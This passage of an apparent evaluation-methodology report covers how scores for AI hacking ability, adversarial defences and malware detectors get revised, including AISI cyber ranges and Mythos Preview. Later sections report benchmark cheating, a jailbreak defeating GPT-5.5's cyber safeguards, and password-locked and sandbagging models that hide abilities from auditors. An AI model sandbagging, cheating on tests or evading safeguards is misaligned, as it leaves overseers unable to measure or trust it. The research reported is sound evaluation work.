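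To search for unknown flaws, the team put a program on an isolated machine and asked Mythos Preview, running in Claude Code, to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model started from a different file, and another copy checked the resulting reports. Finding a previously unknown flaw is good evidence against contamination, since there was no earlier report for the model to memorise.

But developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic couldn't safely publish the rest. Instead, it released hashes, which are short strings calculated from the hidden reports. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company already had the document in April. The hash doesn't show whether the document describes a real or serious flaw. Anthropic relied on contractors to check severity, and they gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198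 reports. The estimate of thousands of serious flaws depends on the unchecked reports being about as reliable.

Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes someone who accepted some of the results but objected that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. Carlini and colleagues write that the model found almost all of the flaws without human help after the first prompt. People still chose the software, built the scaffold and checked the most serious reports.

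### Epoch AI's assessment

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats exploiting flaws separately from finding them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

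The index depends on results from many testers, who counted successes differently. Most scores were for a single attempt, but one set of OpenAI tests allowed 16. Epoch AI also had to adjust for tasks that no model could solve. On ExploitGym, for example, it treated 65% as the maximum because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allowed the required attack. Any maximum of 50% or more led to similar results. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests, and the 100% score on one of them was based on Anthropic's statement that the model had exploited every flaw tested. The direction of the result is convincing, particularly alongside the Firefox experiment, but the interval summarizes it better than "seven months".

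Epoch AI found no benchmark for detecting flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it used public records from 21 major organisations. Reports of serious flaws in those records exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The increase coincided with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. If spending on the search rises several times over, the number of flaws found may rise sharply even if the model is no better at finding them.

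Other evidence was mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Both companies had received free credits from Anthropic. The start-up AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering it.

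In curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false ones. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. But those tools, including AI scanners, had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That could still save human reviewers a lot of work.

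The assessment therefore narrowed Anthropic's claim without overturning it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues also emphasized exploitation in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026), writing that this ability had concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests.

### GPT-5.5 and the claim of a unique leap

AISI tested GPT-5.5 within weeks of its first report on Mythos Preview. On expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* put Mythos Preview at 73%. GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead is smaller than the 4.4-point drop in Mythos Preview's own figure, so the two models were effectively level. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network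 attacks.

Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available, whereas Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. But the evidence doesn't fully support the title. AISI's tasks mix finding weaknesses with exploiting them in purpose-built exercises, so the result doesn't show how the models compare at finding unknown flaws in real software.

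The comparison also used an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that this version was very close to GPT-5.5, but that the April version was much better. Scores on several of the first benchmarks used to compare the models were also nearly at their maximum, which hid the difference. After receiving a newer version, AISI similarly warned that later iterations of the same model can change estimates of frontier capabilities.

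GPT-5.5's results undermine the idea that the leap from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was peculiar to Anthropic, though they don't weaken the evidence that the leap happened. AISI concluded that the gains extended beyond one family of models and might be a by-product of general progress in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic had given much the same explanation for Mythos Preview, which it hadn't explicitly trained to hack. If that explanation is right, other developers' models will gain similar abilities whether or not their makers aim for them. Anthropic's lead over GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index was about four months, and even that is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

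### What an announcement has to specify

The ARC Prize Foundation's December report included the number of tasks, samples and tokens, the cost, and the fact that OpenAI had trained the model on public examples. Those details later helped explain why the released o3 scored so much lower. For FrontierMath, readers had little more than Chen's phrase about aggressive settings.

To repeat a benchmark result, an outsider needs the exact version of the model and the questions, the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts. The announcement must also explain how the tester chose among several answers and scored runs that returned no answer. To interpret the result, the outsider also needs to know whether customers can use the same version and compute, and whether the developer had access to the questions or answers.

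A count of newly found flaws depends on how hard someone looked, so readers need to know the size of the search to interpret it. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The total cost is therefore the more useful figure. Giving Opus 4.6 the same code and budget would show how much the new model added, provided people checked both models' reports in the same way.

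AI developers can't publish everything at once when the details would help attackers. But they can commit to a date for releasing the evidence, as Anthropic did when it promised to replace each hash with its report within 135 days of notifying the affected developer. They can also give independent testers access, as long as the testers identify which version they received.

The scores in a launch announcement can also change. When OpenAI launched its Astra model in September 2026, a competitor's score in the launch post went from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and stood at 83% the next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post. OpenAI described adjustments between draft and publication as normal, but readers who saved different copies had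 different estimates for the same models. Epoch AI instead numbers each version of FrontierMath and dates the changes, so readers can tell that o3's 10% predates both the larger token budget and the corrected problems.

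## Fixed tests compared with attackers and defenders who adapt

Most of the revisions so far came from changes to a model's setup, its tasks or the scoring. A claim that a defence works can also fail when somebody tries a different attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine published defences for image classifiers and defeated six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested 13 more and defeated all of them, although most of the designers had already tried attacks aimed at their own defence. Tests of models that attack computer networks have the opposite problem, since nobody defends AISI's best-known simulated network.

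### The worst case over attacks

Let f(a, x) be 1 if a defended system handles input x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. A static evaluation uses a fixed list of attacks, A₀, and gives

static survival = the average over x of [the minimum of f(a, x) over every a in A₀].

The minimum means that an input survives only if every attack on the list fails. An adaptive attacker can choose from a larger set, A(d), which contains A₀ and any attack that someone could design for the defence d:

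adaptive survival = the average over x of [the minimum of f(a, x) over every a in A(d)].

Adaptive survival is never higher than static survival, because it is the minimum over a larger set of attacks. A measured survival figure is therefore an upper bound that better attacks can only lower, whereas a measured score for a model's ability is a lower bound.

A defense's score also depends on whether the tester picks the strongest attack for the whole test set or for each image. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, with no overlap. The survival rate is 60% if the tester uses only the strongest single attack, but 20% if the tester uses the better attack for each image. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the per-image result.

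An attacker may also get many tries. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if a defence stops 98% of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If two targets in every hundred always fall to the attack and the other 98 never do, the average success rate is still 2%, but repeating the attack on one target gains nothing. Attempts against defences that use randomness are closer to independent. One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested used randomness in its decisions and misclassified unaltered images of digits 5 to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, someone who submitted the same image 100 times would have a 99% chance of at least one error. An adaptive attacker can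 do better still by learning from each failure.

### Re-testing the defences of image classifiers

An attacker can often make an image classifier give the wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers usually set a limit on the change. Many tests use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and allow each colour value of each pixel to change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right whatever change the attacker makes within the limit. Most tests assume that the attacker knows everything about the classifier (the white-box setting).

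Attackers usually find a harmful change to an input by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change increases the classifier's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined removed the gradient or made it misleading, but left the classifier's errors in place. Standard attacks failed to find those errors, and the designers took this as evidence of robustness.

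The original results sometimes included signs that a defence was weaker than reported. Thermometer encoding, a defence that changes how the classifier represents colours, kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the classifier. But images prepared against a different classifier reduced its accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the 80% figure had to be too high. Another defence randomly resizes each image and adds a border. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but an attack in the re-test reduced its accuracy to zero.

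The table gives some results from both re-tests. Several of the defences include adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacked images until it classifies them correctly.

| Defence | Re-tested | Claimed robust accuracy | Robust accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
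| Random resizing and borders | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2020 | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, one version | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the random-resizing test used a different set of images and the ensemble-diversity test allowed only about a third of the usual change to each image.

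Adversarial training on its own was one of the two defences that held up in 2018. Its robust accuracy was 47% in the re-test, which gave no reason to lower its designers' claims. Adding thermometer encoding had appeared to make it much stronger, but the combination did worse than adversarial training alone. Adding ME-Net also made it weaker. The designers had trained these classifiers on weak attacks, so the classifiers learned to resist only weak attacks. Adding Mixup Inference made little difference, since the same classifier had 42.5% robust accuracy without it.

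Researchers became much more careful between the two re-tests. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that designers tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The claims still failed, often because designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

Some failures didn't require a new attack. In the original evaluation of ensemble diversity, which combines several classifiers trained to disagree, some standard attacks ran for only ten steps. Better settings and 250 steps reduced the accuracy from 48% to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%, and a second standard attack eventually reduced it to zero. The first estimate was too high because the testers had stopped the attacker early. AISI's hacking scores with small token budgets were too low for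 much the same reason.

One of the 13 defences protected speech recognition instead of image recognition. On a scale of about 65,000 units, attackers needed a median change of 46 to fool the defended system, compared with 41 for the undefended one.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result of 13 failures out of 13 can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail. But they reported every defence they had initially selected, and the designers of all but one accepted that the attacks worked; the designers of the remaining defence didn't reply. Several of the defeated defences kept some robustness, but less than their designers had claimed.

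### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every defence needs its own attack, comparing defences is slow and depends on the tester's skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a standard minimum test called AutoAttack. It runs four different attacks with fixed settings, and the defence succeeds on an image only if all four fail. Three of the attacks use the gradient in different ways and the fourth doesn't use it, so a defence that disables one attack is less likely to disable them all.

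Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without random components. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had claimed. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result from an attack that had required far more computation. Their nine tests of randomised defences also all gave lower figures than the designers had published.

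The corrections varied so widely that no uniform adjustment could have fixed the published figures. On CIFAR-10 with the usual limit, the figures for 16 of 25 defences changed by less than 6 points, while the other nine fell by between 11 and 40. The two highest published figures, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.5% and 26.9%. The original adversarial training fell only from 47% to 44%, and rose from 17th place to 10th.

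AutoAttack gives an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, but only a mathematical proof that no allowed change to an input can succeed gives a lower bound. Croce and Hein had both bounds for one classifier of handwritten digits. Its designers had claimed 96.38% robust accuracy, AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. The true figure lies within that range of about 0.6 points. Bounds this close are rare, because proofs often guarantee much lower robust accuracy than the classifier actually has.

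*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard, based on AutoAttack, that tests defences under the same limits and with the same attacks. The organisers run the standard test themselves instead of relying on the designers' scores. If another attack produces a lower score, they list it next to the AutoAttack result, so each entry can be revised after publication. Early versions covered more than 120 evaluations, and the best entries were still forms of adversarial training.

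AutoAttack, the standard test, can also overestimate robustness. k-Winners-Take-All is a defence that deliberately disrupts the gradient. Its designers claimed 52.4% robust accuracy for one version, but AutoAttack found 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that the one attack in AutoAttack that ignores the gradient had done much better than the three that use it, so they repeated that attack 30 times and got 7.4%. AutoAttack had therefore corrected most of the error in the original claim, but its estimate was still too high. For a similar version with a claimed accuracy of 50.0%, an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed specifically for this defence reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

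RobustBench now flags any result in which the gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other attacks have finished. It also excludes three kinds of defence that AutoAttack can't measure reliably: those with no usable gradient, those that make random decisions, and those that run a search each time they classify an image. These rules make the leaderboard more trustworthy, but they don't measure how good the excluded defences are.

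Once designers know the standard test, they can tune their defences to pass it, so Croce and colleagues ask outsiders to submit new attacks. The test also covers only small changes to pixels, whereas a real attacker could put a visible patch on an object or choose an unusual photograph. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use.

RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), which adds ordinary classifiers for comparison. Robust classifiers remain less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, and the gap is larger on harder image sets. For a company that expects few attacks, the top-ranked classifier might therefore make more errors than an ordinary one.

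Defences of language models have followed the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and prompt injections are hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

### "The Last Ones", a network without defenders

In tests of hacking ability, the model attacks a network that does not adapt. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began with capture-the-flag tasks, but that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks whose weaknesses an attacker must exploit in sequence.

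In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a small company network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The full attack has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move from one computer to another and figure out how unfamiliar software works. It has standard hacking tools and, in the longest runs, a budget of 100 million tokens.

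Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version, which AISI had tested by May, finished in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, one more than Digital Watch had reported from AISI's first results. These rates are imprecise, since six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full attack in AISI's later comparison of open and closed models.

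AISI wrote in April that it couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders, defensive software or penalties for setting off alarms. A model can scan every computer on the range, try hundreds of passwords and leave obvious traces without affecting its score, but on a monitored network the scanning alone might get it locked out.

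AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a route for the attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-completion of The Last Ones therefore poorly predicted how it would do against better security. The success of the two newer models is stronger evidence of a threat to real companies than any result on the earlier range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

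Stronger controls differ from an opponent who adapts. A firewall with fixed rules makes a network harder to enter, but it doesn't detect an attack under way and change its rules in response.

AISI also ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what the public versions will do when asked. How much protection the safeguards add depends on how attackers and defenders adapt. Experts working with AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, which made that result out of date, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

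### Tests in which defenders respond

Let s(a, d) be the probability that attack a succeeds against defence d. If the defender commits first and the attacker then chooses the best reply, success is the minimum over d of the maximum over a. If the attacker commits first and the defender replies, it is the maximum over a of the minimum over d. The second figure can never be higher:

max over a of [min over d of s(a, d)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of s(a, d)].

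Suppose an attacker has two methods and the defender can block only one of them. The attack always succeeds if the attacker can see which method is blocked, and always fails if the defender can see which method is coming. If neither can see the other's choice and both choose at random, the attack succeeds half the time. The same attacker and defender can therefore produce success rates from 0% to 100%, depending only on what each knows about the other's choice.

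The Last Ones fixes the defender's behavior, d, at "no response". Adding a good defender to the same network shouldn't help the attacker, because the defender could always choose to do nothing. But a bad defender might help the attacker, for example by shutting down the monitoring system in a panic.

At least two tests from 2026 include defenders who respond. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a language-model attacker that receives an entry point and objectives but no script. It attacks networks with and without language-model defenders, which can change the network during the attack. Comparing the two conditions isolates the defenders' effect, but the estimate still depends on how capable they are. If the defenders are poorly elicited, the attacker would look more dangerous than it is, so testers have to work as hard on the defenders as on the attacker.

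*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) measures defenders instead of attackers. Its agents learnt to respond to intrusions by training for two million simulated steps with varied attackers, entry points and network layouts. They then defended a cyber range against an automated attacker called Lore. The researchers also varied Lore's strategy, the network layout and the amount of ordinary user traffic, which makes attacks harder to notice.

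For comparison, five people with experience of reading system logs did the same job. Three faced one of Lore's strategies and two faced the other. All five had to use a single dashboard and a simple web form, whereas professional defenders would normally have more tools. Five people are also too few to show whether people or software defend better.

In a less formal exercise, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff let models attack a copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the original. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access. One combined five separate steps to reach other users' data, using less than £150 of tokens.

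One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced monitoring system detected some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials. Detection therefore depended on which product the defender had bought. The exercise did not test how well defenders would have used the warnings. An attacker with a reason to avoid detection might also have behaved less conspicuously.

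In May, AISI announced plans to add active defences to its own ranges. For now, the evidence that leading models can break into networks is much stronger than the evidence about how often defenders would stop them.

### Malware detectors that lose accuracy

A defence can also get worse with nobody re-testing it, because the attacks it faces in use change. Programs that detect malicious Android apps show this clearly. They learn from apps that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless, and researchers often measure them with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

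F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Researchers had published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for malware detectors, which left almost no room for improvement. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) suspected that the tests were unrealistic. They re-tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of which were malicious.

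Earlier tests had usually mixed apps from different years, so a detector could train on malware from 2016 and then be tested on malware from 2014. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and training on one member makes the others much easier to recognise. With mixed dates, the detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When both trained only on apps from 2014 and were tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

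The share of malware in the test also affects the score. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it correctly detects 80 and raises 18 false alarms, so its precision is 82% and its F1 score is 0.81. If 900 are malicious, it correctly detects 720 and raises only two false alarms, so its F1 score rises to 0.89 although the detector hasn't changed. The best score originally reported for MaMaDroid came from a collection that was 86% malware. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when it was trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, three times its score in the realistic test.

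Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a score that includes the decline. If F(k) is the F1 score in month k and the test lasts N months, the area under time is

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [F(k) + F(k + 1)]/2.

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7. Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three and the lowest AUT. Drebin did better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months but worse over the whole period, so the better choice depends on how often the user can retrain.

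Later studies have found similar declines over longer periods. *LAMDA* (2025) tested detectors on apps from as late as 2025. F1 scores fell over time while the false alarm rate stayed low and stable, so the detectors were mostly missing new malware, and their users would have had little warning. *McNdroid* (2026), which covers 12 years, also found that long-term changes in malware make detectors less reliable. Retraining helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the first study, found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently.

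*Moirae* (2026) presents a malware detector that may stay accurate for longer than older ones. Older detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 became much less accurate on newer apps. CL-Malware's accuracy, for example, fell from 92.5% on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021. Moirae monitors what an app does when it runs and needs no training on labelled examples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% throughout, but it caught only about 77% of the malware from 2021, partly because some malicious behaviour appears only under certain conditions. If the general-purpose AI models inside Moirae were trained on material published after 2021, the comparison also let Moirae use knowledge of the future, which Pendlebury and colleagues ruled out.

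None of these studies proves that malware authors were deliberately evading the detectors. Some of the decline would have happened without adaptive attackers, because Android changed, as did the software libraries that both harmful and harmless apps use. An attacker who had a copy of the detector and tested new malware against it could cause a larger decline, and tests ordered by date don't measure that.

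### Why estimates need a date and a named opponent

A static score usually overstates how well a defence will do against a determined attacker, but it can also understate how well the defence will do in practice. White-box tests assume that the attacker knows the whole system, whereas many real attackers know much less. Athalye and colleagues defeated one defence that rebuilds images from small patches, but its designers thought it might be stronger if the attacker didn't know the exact process. Other attackers may not make the effort, and a spammer with a list of old tricks is a weaker opponent than AutoAttack.

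Scores for attackers can also be too high or too low. A model that finishes The Last Ones might fail on a network that defenders are monitoring. But an attacker outside the test can have human help, a larger budget, and many targets to choose from. If a model could break into only 2% of companies, an attacker using it on 100 randomly chosen companies would still have about an 87% chance of getting into at least one. A low success rate per network may therefore be much less reassuring to a government that has to protect every company than to a single company.

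For defences, Athalye and colleagues recommend specific claims that others can test, such as 90% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 by an attacker with full access. A claim should also name the attack, because k-Winners-Take-All's accuracy was 18.5% or 7.4% depending on the attack, even with the same access and the same limit on changes. Claims should include dates too. For Drebin, "F1 of 0.58 on apps from 2015 and 2016, after training on apps from 2014" shows how old the detector's training data was and which apps it was tested on.

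Mythos Preview's best result on The Last Ones came in May 2026, when the newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts. It started inside the network, which nobody was defending. If a report leaves out the lack of defenders, readers might take 60% as the chance of a successful attack on a defended company, which AISI hadn't measured.

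## How an estimate should be updated

How to update an estimate after a score changes depends on why the score changed. The table lists the main revisions so far. Each delay runs from the first published figure to the revision, except for GPT-3, where it runs from the model's release.

| Case | Cause | Direction and size | Delay | Who found it | Same model tested again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
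| GPT-3, MultiArith | Step-by-step prompt | Up, 3.3% to 44.3% | About 2 years | Outside researchers | Yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | Tools and repeated attempts | Up, 0.05 to 1.00 | About 2 months | Project Zero | Yes |
| GPT-4, InterCode-CTF | Repeated attempts | Up, 40 to 53 of 85 tasks | About a year | Palisade | Yes |
| Frontier models, AISI's hacking tasks | Larger token budget | Up, 2 hours to 14 | Months | AISI itself | Yes |
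| GPT-5, METR's time horizon | New tasks and software | Up 55% | 5 months | METR itself | Yes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), METR's time horizon | New tasks and software | Down 57% | 10 months | METR itself | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, METR's time horizon | Statistical mistake | Down, 14.5 hours to 12 | 11 days | METR itself | No, same runs recalculated |
| Best 30 agents, SWE-bench Verified | Weak tests | Down 14.6 points on average | Varied | Outside researchers | No, same patches regraded |
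| Best 30 agents, SWE-bench Verified | Strict tests | Up 9 points at most (median) | Varied | Outside researchers | No, same patches regraded |
| Sakana's kernels | Cheating | Down, claimed speedups discredited | Days | Outside users | Yes, kernels timed again |
| Claude Opus 4.6, BrowseComp | Cheating | Down 0.24 points | About a month | Anthropic itself | Only some flagged questions |
| o3, FrontierMath | Different version and setup | Down, 25% to 10% | 4 months | Epoch AI | No |
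| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | Different version and setup | Down, 75.7% to 53% | 4 months | ARC Prize | No |
| Thermometer encoding | Adaptive attack | Down, 80% to 30% | Months | Outside researchers | Yes |
| MaMaDroid | Training only on older apps | Down, F1 of 0.83 to 0.32 | 1 to 2 years | Outside researchers | Yes, after retraining |

When better elicitation produces a new score, the old one remains as a record of the old setup, but a score corrected for cheating or weak tests replaces the original. The fastest corrections, to Sakana's speedups and Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, came from people who could check the original material. The improvement to GPT-3's score took two years because someone had to think of a different prompt and measure its effect.

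The average change in this table would be a poor forecast of the next revision, because large changes attract attention and re-tests that confirm the old figure often go unpublished.

### What a success and a failure prove

A valid success immediately raises the lower bound of a capability estimate. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, even if other testers have repeatedly seen it fail. Evaluators still have to check that the success was genuine, and they can't tell from a model's general ability how much checking it needs. AISI found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating, and thinks that developers' training methods substantially influence such attempts.

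A failure counts only as far as the test would have found the capability if the model had it. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a model has a certain capability. Let m be the miss rate, the probability that the test fails to reveal the capability in a model that has it. If models without the capability always fail, the probability that a model has it despite failing is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

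Suppose p is 30% and m is 20%. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability, and 60 of those fail the test. The other 700 also fail, so 60 of the 760 failures, or 8%, come from capable models. If someone then proves that the test misses 60% of capable models, that share rises to 180 out of 880, or 20%.

The estimate has more than doubled for every model that failed the old test, even though no model has changed and nobody has re-tested one. If ten models had failed, the expected number with the capability would rise from 0.8 to 2. A tester who discovers a better method therefore has to reconsider old negative results, starting with the models that people still use.

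A miss rate of 60% is realistic, since the original InterCode-CTF scaffold missed about two-thirds of the tasks that GPT-4o could solve. But the same correction doesn't apply to every model. Naptime greatly raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on buffer overflows and hardly changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Re-testing a few weak and strong models would show how widely a correction applies.

A single newly discovered miss may change an estimate only slightly. Suppose a method has found the capability in eight of ten models known to have it, and then misses it in an eleventh. The estimated miss rate rises from 20% to 27%, but the probability that a model has the capability despite failing the evaluation rises only from 8% to about 10%. The miss matters more if it exposes a fault that affects many models, such as a token cap that ends every long attempt.

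Repeating a failed test helps only if a capable model could fail once and pass the next time. Suppose the probability that a model has the capability is 30%, and each test misses 20% of capable models. Failing one test would reduce the probability to about 8%, and failing a second, independent test would reduce it to 1.7%. If both runs use a scaffold that hides most of each command's output, the model may fail both for the same reason, and the probability would then stay close to 8%.

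### Measuring the miss rate with locked models

To measure a miss rate, testers need models that have a capability but don't show it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by fine-tuning existing ones (training them further). Each model learned to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and a weak one when it didn't. The team then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password as the measure of full ability.

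To hide programming ability, the researchers trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. They also hid abilities in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

Fine-tuning on good examples worked best. For tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Fine-tuning on examples from one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others.

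Poor examples, written by a weaker Llama model, were less effective. The locked models did better than Llama but often remained far below their score with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples. The model attempts a problem, a grader marks the answer, and training makes successful answers more likely. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer there for training to reinforce.

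*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation techniques on password-locked models and on a more resistant kind, whose internal representations are disrupted when the password is absent. Prompting recovered hidden answers to multiple-choice questions from both kinds. Only fine-tuning recovered the resistant models' programming ability.

These results give m for a particular method, task and way of hiding the ability. A low miss rate for fine-tuning can't be applied to a test that relies on prompts. The experiments also can't measure how well testers find an ability that nobody has seen, because they require a known score for comparison.

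### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that sandbags on tests of dangerous abilities would look safer than it is, and careful prompting might not reveal its full ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can find such models. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless given a password. The other team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the underperforming models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. One of the harmless models was a copy of the model the team used as its honest baseline, with extra layers that did nothing.

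The team then had another 80 hours in which it could train the models. It fine-tuned each one on a single correct solution to a test problem, which exposed a sandbagger called Cedar. The team ran out of time before trying the method on the one test where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. Later analysis found that the method would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

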